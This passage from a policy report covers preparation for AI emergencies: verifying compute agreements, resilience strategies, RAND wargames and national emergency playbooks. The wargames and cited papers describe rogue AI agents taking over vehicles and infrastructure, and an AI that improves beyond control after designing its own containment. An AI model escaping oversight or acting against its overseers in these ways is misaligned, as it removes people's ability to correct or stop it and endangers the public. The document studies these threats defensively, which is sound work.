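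Sampling can work well when there are many violations to find. If inspectors re-run a random 1% of jobs and the other side has disguised 300 forbidden ones, the inspectors have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. If the forbidden work needs only ten jobs, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling will not find work done in an undeclared data centre. The institute therefore wants intelligence agencies to track foreign chips with satellites, informants and supply-chain records.

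An advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes perhaps tens of millions. The institute proposes a consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to provide the hardware and fund research. The consortium would also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about their computing clusters and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else cheated. Most of the promising methods are not yet working prototypes, and a fully verifiable data centre would probably take a series of pilot projects.

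Verification is the most specialised of the four capabilities. It would be worth little if AI levelled off or if rivals never wanted an agreement, although companies could still use it to show one another that they had not trained their models on dangerous virology data. If the two governments did want to limit AI research but had no verification technology, they would have to rely on intrusive inspections or shut down whole data centres. A better option is worth tens of millions of dollars, even if the chance of needing it is low.

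### Riding out the arrival of AGI

The AGI Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller puts resilience at the centre of competition with China. The name comes from nuclear strategy, where "riding out" an attack meant being able to survive it without having to respond at once. Nikita Lalwani explains on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. If both sides have this ability, a first strike would be suicidal for either of them.

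In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, Mueller compares the change he and Frelinger hope for in the competition over AGI to one that took place over years during the Cold War. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack could disarm it. By the late 1960s, their forces were much harder to destroy, and leaders could take more time over decisions in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller compare the present period to running unmapped rapids, where keeping the boat upright matters more than being fastest.

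Under the strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and improve its ability to quickly counter new AI-enabled weapons. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog's review of the strategy, lists measures such as hardening and dispersing infrastructure and protecting key people. It also describes two proposed bodies: a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up the response and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for threats.

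Rideout is much less aggressive than some alternatives. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, summarises a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will use cyberattacks or even physical strikes to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of such threats. Resilience helps because a rival gains less from attacking data centres that can recover quickly. But the blog's reviewer warns that China might see this hardening as preparation for a confrontation. The reviewer also doubts that Rideout would be "relatively low-cost", since it could require heavy spending and slow American AI companies.

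A runaway lead would be a more serious problem. Unlike nuclear weapons, AGI might improve itself. Suppose one country is a year ahead and AI capabilities double every six months in both countries. The leader's AI is four times as capable, and the ratio stays the same. If the leader's AI then starts doubling every month while the other country's continues as before, the ratio reaches about 4,000 after another year. The reviewer argues that in that case, riding out the transition might only postpone strategic irrelevance.

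The weaker country would not necessarily be helpless, because it only needs to be able to retaliate. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that a disarming first strike is nearly impossible because the attacker does not know where all the enemy's launchers and submarines are, and its missiles are not fast and precise enough to destroy every silo before the enemy can fire. But a large enough lead in AI might help an attacker solve these problems. Rideout is therefore a good strategy for a long or uneven transition, but a much weaker one for a sudden jump unless the United States also stays close to the frontier.

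### Resilience as an advantage

Jackson goes further and argues that resilience can help a country win. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. AI agents will make such systems even more complex, so Jackson expects a steady stream of accidents. He draws on earlier work that put the cost of plausible AI incidents at millions of dollars to billions or more. He argues that the long-run outcome depends on how much of AI's benefit remains after a country has paid for the accidents.

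He describes four scenarios between extreme abundance and human extinction. In Scenario 1, AI accidents are like occasional small fires that are mostly local and do little damage, and the net benefit is large. In Scenario 2, accidents are more frequent or more serious, and the net benefit is small. In Scenario 3, they are like wildfires, with damage that spreads between industries and perhaps countries and slightly exceeds the benefits. In Scenario 4, they are like a firestorm, where other people's AI accidents repeatedly harm everyone and the near-catastrophic damage far exceeds the benefits.

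In the two middle scenarios, Jackson supposes that a country that comes second in the race to advanced AI has accident costs 5% lower than the winner's, which eventually puts it ahead. The table extends his example to all four scenarios, assuming that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and that the winner starts five years earlier. The 5% is Jackson's notional figure, and the other numbers are invented.

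| Scenario | Winner's accident costs per year | Winner's net result per year | Runner-up's net result per year | When the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large net benefit | 20 | 80 | 81 | 400 years after it starts |
| 2. Small net benefit | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 11 years after it starts |
| 3. Small net cost | 103 | −3 | 2.15 | Already ahead when it starts |
| 4. Large net cost | 200 | −100 | −90 | Already ahead when it starts |

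A small advantage in resilience is therefore worth most when costs are close to benefits. In Scenario 1, this advantage hardly matters, and a country would do better to adopt AI early. In Scenario 3, the advantage turns a loss into a gain. In Scenario 4, cutting costs by 5% still leaves a disaster, and a country would need far stronger defences.

The example also assumes that the runner-up eventually gets equally good AI. If the winner could use its five-year lead to pull further ahead, or to stop others from catching up, suffering less damage from accidents might never make up the difference. Jackson sets such extreme cases aside, so his argument is strongest where AI spreads and accidents do a lot of damage.

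Companies may also underinvest in resilience, because a careful company can still suffer from a careless supplier's accident. Jackson notes that researchers raised the same worry about protecting infrastructure after the September 11 attacks. He suggests that companies could work together or that governments could take the lead. Insurers might also help by charging careless companies more. Many of the resilience measures also work before anyone knows who or what caused the incident.

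### Where each capability helps

The table compares the four capabilities across the six futures that planners should consider at a minimum. The ratings are judgements about how much each capability would help if it were ready in time. Biological defences score well even if AI progress levels off, because they would also help against natural epidemics. Verification could reassure a frightened rival before it used force, but it would do little about criminals who already had powerful AI. Analysis teams might expose an attempt to seize power at home, unless they reported to the people attempting it.

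| Capability | Close race | Rapid spread | AI levels off | Loss of control | Power grab at home | Rival uses force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer software and manual backups | Medium | High | High | High | Medium | High |
| Biological detection and stockpiles | Low | High | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Analysis and attribution teams | High | High | Medium | High | Depends on who controls them | High |
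| Chip verification | High | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |

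## What do crisis exercises show is missing?

The ratings in the table above are guesses about crises that have not happened. Exercises can partly check them by showing planners which tools people look for in an imagined emergency and don't find. RAND runs a series of such exercises called "Day After AGI". It had held 52 of them using nine scenarios by October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now gives the total as "hundreds".

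### How the exercises work

The format comes from older RAND work. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes exercises that took senior security officials and telecommunications representatives through a hypothetical crisis to find out which policy questions needed answers. The AGI version lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level body that advises the president in an emergency, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each player represents the interests of a post without imitating the person who holds it. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

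In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis, and they discuss what to recommend. In the second, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and the facilitator ends by asking what the players now think of their earlier advice. Some groups also work backwards to identify what the government could have done beforehand.

RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs to find the key issues the advice depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the playbooks players thought should already exist. Notetakers also record needs that are only implicit in the discussion, so some items on the lists are RAND's interpretation rather than a player's request.

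### Who launched the attack?

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times, starting in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players have to advise the president without knowing who is responsible. A week later in the game, they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate.

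Smith and colleagues report that the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the crisis. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation.

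An invented example shows how much evidence a president would need. It leaves out terrorists and scores three responses, with higher numbers being better.

| Response | China is responsible | A rogue AI is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 60 | −100 |
| Cooperate with China | −40 | 80 |
| Strengthen defences and keep investigating | 20 | 20 |

If p is the probability that China is responsible, the expected value of mobilising is 160p − 100 and that of cooperating is 80 − 120p. The president should cooperate if p is below 50%, mobilise if it is above 75%, and otherwise strengthen defences and keep investigating. To justify cooperating or mobilising, investigators would have to move the estimate below 50% or above 75%, but they would not have to prove who was responsible.

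The third response helps only if there are useful things to do in the meantime. Players named several that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They called these "no-regret" options, but here the term means only that the choice does not depend on who the culprit is. Isolating a data centre could still be an expensive mistake if the attackers had not compromised it.

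### Switches and plans that did not exist

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which vulnerable systems were in use across the country, or how to shut down only some of them. They had no list of what to shut down first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which did not show what was most exposed.

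Even a good list would leave practical problems. Private companies, some of them foreign, make and run most of these machines. A remote shutdown command might not work on a robot that an attacker already controlled, so some players wanted physical switches. In two runs, players worried that putting shutdown switches in so many products would create security and civil rights problems.

The players also found no plan for fighting a rogue AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They wanted a prepared channel to Beijing for such an emergency, and rules for using force against an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials might be unable to coordinate a response without a separate,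 trusted system.

Players in two runs wanted a plan for talking to the public but disagreed about what it should tell people to do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Writing the plan in advance would let officials debate this before people started destroying machines, though it would not settle the disagreement.

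### A company says it has reached AGI

The main problem in the Two Moonshots scenario, in which nobody has attacked the United States, is whether to believe a claim. After the news of China's twelve-month AGI programme, a leading American company announces that its system has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended heavily on whether they believed in a first-mover advantage, a lasting lead for whoever reached AGI first. Players who believed in one wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The players' differing definitions of AGI could also confuse them about how much time the government had. An adviser who uses the term for a system that will soon improve itself may think the government has weeks to act, while one who means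 a system that can do most office work may think it has years. They could disagree about emergency powers without realizing that they mean different systems.

Players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. CAISI or another expert team could do part of this by testing the company's system. But testing would not show how soon a rival could copy the system or how well each country would use it, so a president with an excellent technical report might still not know whether the advantage would last.

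The players also wanted the government to have a framework for dealing with AI companies before a company asked for help. Without one, the government would have to negotiate money, access and security with a company that knew far more about the system than any official did.

### How a repair can look like a threat

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, which six groups played in 2025. American intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO that can find and repair software flaws very quickly. The United States had been using such flaws to get into Chinese networks, and it starts to lose that access. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications companies and disrupt Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to China but does not rule out a third party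 or an AI that has escaped its operators' control.

Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or exploit the remaining access, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They had little reliable information about what the Chinese system could do or how close American systems were to matching it.

Part of what alarmed the players was defensive. When a country repairs its own software, foreign spies lose a way in, and a rival may find this as alarming as Beijing might find the Rideout strategy. The exercise doesn't show how Chinese leaders would react, since Americans and their colleagues were playing Americans, but it suggests that resilience may need to be paired with some diplomacy.

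### Beyond a cyberattack on America

The same gaps recur in quite different crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning, which supports putting disease detection near the top of the list of capabilities. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them.

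In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, and its campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The exercise showed a gap between the federal government and the states. Local officials might face the crisis first, without clear communication from federal agencies or much understanding of the systems under attack.

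*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. Players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether this was one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. In the second turn, an equally capable model appears that has few safeguards and that anyone can download. The government then loses even the influence it had over FlowGPT's developer.

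RAND Europe ran these sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, so they are not fully independent of the American series. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, held a separate exercise in Washington in April 2025. Its players faced ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. The think tank's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang, who thought there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. Huang also thought it seemed impossible to write a plan that covered every threat.

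The US Army held an exercise on a narrower problem, joined by Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies. Breaking Defense reports that the exercise was set in 2027 and that the enemy used AI to launch repeated cyberattacks, adapting each time to the Army's defences. The Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, asked whether people should supervise defensive AI less closely under such an attack than in peacetime. The Army should decide this before an attack, because the attacks may adapt faster than people can respond.

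Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have also privately rehearsed emergencies in which a rogue AI damages power, water, banking or communications. The rehearsals cover how to explain such an event to Congress. The Robot Insurgency players thought the government might have to borrow these companies' experts, so it would make sense for the government and the companies to hold some exercises together.

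### When the rules decide the result

In a July 2026 exercise, a bipartisan team from two House committees faced an AI agent that played Beijing in a crisis over Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than the other side.

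According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the American team spread its defences widely while the agent concentrated its attacks. The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for about three to five days, then also attacked commercial software that the military relies on for transport, and finally targeted the data in that software. The military lesson is plausible, because a short delay could matter a great deal if China were moving against Taiwan.

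But some of the result follows from the rules. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on each of ten targets. An attacker who can see this needs six tokens to win a target, so it can win five of them, even if it knows nothing about Chinese doctrine. CSIS concludes that the exercise demonstrated how effectively an agent can mimic Beijing. To show that, CSIS would have to compare the agent's choices with those of real Chinese planners, or at least of human experts playing the same role.

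Human moderators can decide results in the same way. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to AGI, in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That may be right, but the moderator assumed it, so citing the game as evidence against export controls would be circular.

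RAND's scenarios have this problem as well. Attribution was bound to matter in Robot Insurgency, because the writers hid the culprit and then revealed it. Players in the Societal Warfare games concluded that hostile propaganda works because people already distrust the government and AI companies, but they could not have learned this about the American public from a two-hour game.

### What the exercises can establish

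According to RAND's breakdown, Robot Insurgency had 50 players across its four runs. Only 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the same run. In another run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND invited officials from agencies that AGI might affect, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people its specialists recommended. These players probably took the scenario more seriously than a typical cabinet would. The European exercises are stronger in this respect because all their players were senior officials.

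RAND also ran the exercise only four times. If only half of all possible groups would ask for a way to shut down selected machines, four groups in a row would still do so one time in 16. RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the runs were not exact repeats.

Later reports draw on more games. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* each combine 26. Both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society from overlapping periods, so some games probably count in both totals. For the economic report, an AI tool synthesised the notes before people reviewed the result, which could hide disagreements if the reviewers did not go back to the original notes.

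Quick agreement among players can be misleading too. The Conversation's *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises* (2025) describes a RAND Europe game about AI in health care in which players typically reached consensus within minutes. They may all have seen the best answer or followed the first confident speaker. The article reports that researchers are calling for better experimental design.

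Exercises are much better at finding gaps than at measuring how common or serious they are. If one group of players asks for a list of vulnerable systems and cannot get it, officials can quickly check whether such a list exists. If it does, but in an office the players had never heard of, the government has a different problem, because a list that senior officials cannot find is of little use in an emergency.

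The players' wishes are weaker evidence about what to buy. A group may ask for instant attribution although nobody knows how to provide it, or for shutdown switches without considering that an attacker might use them. Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with some of the missing capabilities in place. RAND could tell a randomly chosen half of the groups who launched the attack and leave the rest to guess. If both halves gave the same advice, faster attribution would look less valuable, and some of the money might be better spent on backup systems. If the advice differed, engineers would still have to find out whether they could identify the attacker in time.

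## What should an emergency playbook contain, and how is it kept current?

Players in the crisis exercises kept asking for emergency playbooks that nobody had written. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends two kinds. A policy playbook lists the powers the government could use, and the rules it could change quickly, if AI became dangerous in a new way. An incident playbook is for containing damage that has already begun.

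No playbook can foresee every detail. In *American Crisis Management for a New Era*, Stares and Ladnier describe the four playbooks they wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, as scaffolding rather than scripts. They argue that foreign policy crises are similar enough to plan for, since most of those the United States faced after the Cold War grew out of about a dozen kinds of instability, such as coups and insurgencies. People planning for AI emergencies have far fewer past cases to learn from, so their first drafts will probably contain more mistakes.

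### From the trigger to the end

A playbook starts with the trigger that puts it into effect. Without a trigger, officials may lose time debating whether there is an emergency, as players in the European exercises did. The playbook then names one person to make decisions, and a deputy in case that person is abroad, asleep or under investigation.

Legal authority is probably the part of a playbook that takes the most work to prepare. Egan and colleagues list the main American emergency powers, several of which have gaps that matter for AI. Under the National Emergencies Act, a president can declare an emergency and activate more than 130 powers in other laws. The law presidents use most often, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets them block foreign transactions, but only if the emergency comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security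 Agency (CISA) can order federal civilian agencies to fix or disconnect vulnerable systems, and in 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect one company's remote-access software. It cannot order an AI company to fix or disconnect the company's own systems.

The Defense Production Act gives presidents broad power over American industry. The Biden administration used it to make AI companies report on their most powerful models. Critics thought this stretched a defence law too far, and the Trump administration ended the practice in January 2025. As of November 1, 2025, the act's main powers had expired and Congress had not renewed them, so any playbook that relied on them at that point would have included steps the government lacked the legal authority to take under the act.

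The playbook should then list the first actions, by hour and then by day. *Short-Fuse Crisis Checklist* (Stares and Ladnier, 2026) gives officials six hours to establish what has happened, who is in danger and whom to notify. Between the first day and the third, officials choose a realistic goal and look for the trade-offs. Stares and Ladnier estimate that a government can make a public statement within hours, while sanctions, military moves and joint action with allies take days to weeks. Officials therefore must start preparing the slower measures before they know whether they will need them.

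The contact list should include people at AI companies, cloud providers and foreign governments who will answer at any hour. The playbook should list each option's likely side effects, because officials under pressure may think only about the effect they want. It should also name a spokesperson and include a draft public statement. Finally, it should include a rule for ending emergency measures, which planners may be tempted to put off writing.

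### A stolen model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Somebody who copies them may be able to run the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to apply emergency planning to AI, describes a hypothetical American company that pauses work on a powerful model because its safeguards are not ready. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to develop stronger ones, which the state might lose control of or use for attacks. The paper concludes that the government has few options once the weights are stolen, and that most of the preparation should go into preventing the theft.

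A playbook for this emergency needs two triggers. The first is suspected theft, such as an unexplained data transfer from the servers that hold the weights. The second is evidence that a copy has left the company.

There may be little time to stop a theft of model weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the thief can send out 1 gigabit per second. Copying them would take about four and a half hours, so a committee that met the next morning would be too late. If the company had already limited outgoing traffic from those servers to 50 megabits per second, the copying would take nearly four days.

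The security officer on duty at the company should therefore be able to cut the connection without asking anyone. Suppose a half-day disconnection costs $30 million, a completed theft would do $10 billion of damage, and cutting the connection has a 50% chance of stopping a theft in progress. Disconnecting is worthwhile if the chance of an ongoing theft is above 0.6% (30 million divided by half of 10 billion). Accusing a foreign government requires much stronger evidence, and only the president should decide to make that accusation.

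The timetable below is an illustration. The "government lead" is one official whom the playbook names in advance, perhaps the deputy national security adviser.

| Time since the first trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Cut the servers' outside connections, save the access records and call the FBI | The company's security officer on duty |
| Hours 1 to 6 | Suspend access for everyone who could have copied the weights, find out whether a copy has left and alert the White House | The company's chief executive, with FBI advice |
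| Hours 6 to 24 | Warn other AI companies and close allies, and ask cloud providers to look for anyone running the stolen model | The government lead |
| Days 2 and 3 | Contact the suspected government, prepare sanctions and choose whether to accuse it publicly | The president |
| Days 4 to 14 | Help hospitals, banks and power companies to prepare for attacks that use the model, and review every emergency measure | The government lead, who reports to Congress |

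Most of these steps have drawbacks. Cutting the connection may interrupt service to the company's customers, and it alerts the thief. Most employees who lose access will be innocent, and they may include the people who understand the servers best. The search would require cloud providers to look into their customers' private work, and a state with its own data centres could avoid it entirely. CISA cannot order the company to disconnect its servers, so the company and the government should sign an agreement on disconnection in advance.

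If the company keeps the incident secret, investigators can watch a suspected insider, but other AI companies won't be warned that the same spies may be inside them too. A reasonable compromise is to tell those companies' security chiefs within a day and the public within a week, unless the president gives written reasons for waiting.

The president may also want to destroy the stolen copy with a cyberattack. Wasil and colleagues suggest disrupting a suspected attacker's operations before a theft. A cyberattack is less likely to succeed after a theft. If the thief has made three copies and each attack has a 70% chance of deleting one, the chance of deleting all three is about a third (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The thief's government might also treat the cyberattack as an act of war.

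The playbook needs a separate branch for an American employee who steals the weights and posts them online. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act might not apply, because the emergency would not come from abroad. Secrecy would be pointless once the weights were public, so the government would do better to announce the leak at once and focus on helping defenders.

An end rule for this emergency is hard to write because nobody can undo the theft, so measures that last "until the threat is over" may never end. Each measure should have an end condition that can be met. For example, the servers could go back online once investigators have found and closed the route the thief used, and employees could regain access after 14 days unless the FBI has specific evidence against them.

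### A plan the White House used

In late 2021, American intelligence indicated that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Hoffman (2025), in *War in Ukraine*, reviews an account by Alexander Bick, who led the White House's "Tiger Team" planning group. The administration had planned badly for its withdrawal from Kabul that summer, so the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, approved a team to work full time on a possible invasion and the American response.

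Ten days before the invasion, *Inside the White House Preparations for a Russian Invasion* (Nakashima and Parker, 2022) reported that the team had considered scenarios from a limited show of force to a full-scale attack. The team had held two exercises of several hours each, one with cabinet officials. Its playbook covered the first two weeks of an invasion. Bick brought in departments including Defense, State, Energy and Treasury, according to a repost of the article by Hot Air (2022).

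The planners kept working after the war began. The Japan Times (2022) reported in March that the team was meeting three times a week to plan for Russian use of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and for attacks on supply convoys inside NATO territory.

Bick told the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, that building the coalition that supported Ukraine would have been much harder, if not impossible, without the preparation. He was judging his own project, though Hoffman credits him with honesty about its failures of imagination.

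The planning had limits. Sullivan thought the evidence of an invasion was overwhelming, but Taipei Times (2026) recounts that European allies did not believe it because an invasion made no sense to them. After a model theft, American officials might have the same trouble persuading an ally to search its data centres, so they should agree with allies beforehand on what evidence would be enough. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* adds that leading experts foresaw the attack but badly misjudged the strength of the two armies.

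### A plan it left on the shelf

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015, government staff wrote a 69-page playbook for the next pandemic. Just Security describes a practical document containing questions to ask, officials who could answer them, decisions leaders had to make early and sample papers for meetings. Axios' *Road not taken* (2020) reports that the Trump administration received a briefing on the playbook in 2017 but never fully adopted it. The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'* recounts that in 2018 the national security adviser, John Bolton, removed an official enthusiastic about the playbook and disbanded the office that kept it.

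In March 2020 a National Security Council official said that the playbook was dated and that newer plans had replaced it. But the administration did not stick to its newer plans either, according to HSGAC (2022), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate's homeland security committee. The report is partisan, but it draws on more than 90 interviews and briefings and also criticises earlier administrations. The administration's own COVID-19 plan, issued in mid-March, confirmed that the health department was in charge. On March 18 the president ordered FEMA, the disaster relief agency, to take over the next day, although it had never led the response to an infectious disease. The health department had already ceded the lead once, to a task force under the vice president.

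Even a president who followed the 2016 playbook exactly would have run short of equipment. HSGAC found that the national stockpile held 12.5 million respirators, many of them expired, when health workers were likely to need at least 1.7 billion. But Philip Zelikow, who helped lead a private investigation of the American response, told Brangham and Norris of PBS that the response would have failed even with ten million tests in warehouses, because nobody had a strategy for using them.

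The Tiger Team's plan had several advantages over the pandemic playbook. Its authors were still in their posts when they needed it, the departments that would carry it out had helped to prepare it, and cabinet members had rehearsed it. But the team's task was easier, because it knew from intelligence which country would attack and roughly when. An AI playbook may go unused for years and through a change of president, so its writers should probably give more weight to what happened to the pandemic playbook.

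### Who takes charge

American plans for cyberattacks show how a government can divide the work in advance. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security helps victims protect their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence. Senior officials from the national security agencies also meet regularly in a Cyber Response Group, so they already know one another when an attack comes. For a major incident they can set up a second group to run the response, as they did in 2020 after hackers got into federal agencies through updates to SolarWinds software.

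This arrangement suits a model theft but not a virus designed with AI. Egan and colleagues want a permanent working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the National Security Council and the White House science office, to write policy playbooks for a range of dangers. Joint leadership may work for planning, but in an emergency one person needs the final say. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (HSGAC) found that overlapping laws had left the health and homeland security departments unclear about who led in a pandemic.

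By November 2025, federal agencies had only partly adapted their incident plans to AI. In January 2025, CISA had published a guide, drawing on two exercises, to help companies voluntarily share information about AI-related cyberattacks. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told agencies to add AI to CISA's main incident playbooks. The broader national plan for cyber incidents dated from 2016, and a draft update from late 2024 was still not final.

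Egan and colleagues also want the new playbooks to define "AI incident" to cover attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse of AI that endanger infrastructure or national security. If the definition covered only cyberattacks, an agency might not know what to do about an AI system that escaped without anyone attacking it.

### When an AI system escapes control

Wasil and colleagues describe a company that lets AI do most of its research until the system improves too fast for anyone to control. Within 48 hours of the warning signs, they would have the government halt the system's development, secure its weights and bring AI experts together with national security officials. These are sensible first steps, but a playbook has to identify a law or a contract that lets the government halt development and secure the weights.

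The warning also has to reach the right person. A junior official might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not understand why a system that is good at AI research is dangerous. Wasil and colleagues suggest setting up a hotline with specially trained staff and regularly interviewing researchers at the top three to five companies, perhaps monthly.

In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, earlier versions of the AI have designed most of the security meant to contain it. Responders should therefore have their own tools and a way to cut the power that does not depend on the company's software. Wasil and colleagues speculate that the United States would later nationalise advanced AI development and seek an agreement with China. Those decisions would be the president's, but planners can use the playbook to prepare the options in advance.

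Later proposals deal more with preparation than with the first hours of an emergency. Egan and colleagues recommend discussing incident response with rivals as well as allies. In 2026, the Institute for Progress proposed guidelines for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and Mengesha proposed a registry where companies and agencies would file their response plans. The guidelines and the registry could each supply material for a loss-of-control playbook, but they are not playbooks themselves.

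### Keeping the plan current

A playbook needs a named owner whose main job is to maintain it. Snyder (2025) studied every issue that came up at National Security Council meetings from 1947 to 1993 and found that crises drew attention away from other business. If the owner also handles the White House's daily emergencies, they will probably keep postponing updates to the playbook. Al Majalla's *How to Prepare for a National Security Crisis* notes that only the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security regularly plan for contingencies.

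The playbook's owner also has to outlast the people who wrote it. Stares and Ladnier observe that efforts to establish systematic planning at the State Department rarely survive the administration that started them. Wasil and colleagues propose a permanent AI emergency preparedness office. If Congress created it by law, a new national security adviser could not simply disband it, although Congress or the president might still leave it without money or staff.

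An annual review of the playbook is too slow for AI. Egan and colleagues point out that the length of software tasks AI could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI and the AI Action Plan that followed. At that pace, it would grow almost ninefold between annual reviews. A workable schedule might be to check the phone numbers and legal powers every three months and the whole plan every six.

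The playbook's owner should also review it within days of a major model release, to check whether the new model could defeat any of the planned steps, for example by imitating an official's voice on the phone, and whether it could help the responders.

After an incident, the owner needs to know what went wrong, and companies may be reluctant to say. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, found in 2024 that avoidable errors by Microsoft had let Chinese hackers into American officials' email. But the board could not force companies to hand over evidence, and it completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues propose a similar board for AI incidents, with full-time members and the power to demand evidence. The original board published its findings on Microsoft almost a year after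 the hack. That would be too slow for AI, so the new board should publish preliminary findings within weeks.

### Powers that never lapse

Presidents declared 71 national emergencies under the National Emergencies Act between 1976 and 2025. Each one lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal takes little more than a notice, and presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote, as President Trump did twice in 2019 to keep his emergency on the Mexican border.

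Emergency powers over AI could be especially tempting to keep. A president who took control of a company's best model to protect it from theft might later use it to spy on opponents. Agencies could also misuse the faster rulemaking procedures, which critics say they already use to push through controversial regulations.

The best safeguard is to make the powers expire unless someone other than the president agrees to extend them. Congress could pass a law now that limits extraordinary AI measures to 30 days and requires a vote for any extension. A divided Congress might let a measure lapse while the country still needed it, but Congress can move quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, the CARES Act, a huge pandemic relief package, went from first negotiations to the president's signature in little more than a week.

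Another useful limit comes from the law that governs CISA's directives, which requires the agency to use the least intrusive means possible for the shortest practicable period. For AI, Congress could also require two officials from different agencies to approve any use of a model the government has seized, and an independent inspector to receive a record of every order.

### Rehearsals that can fail

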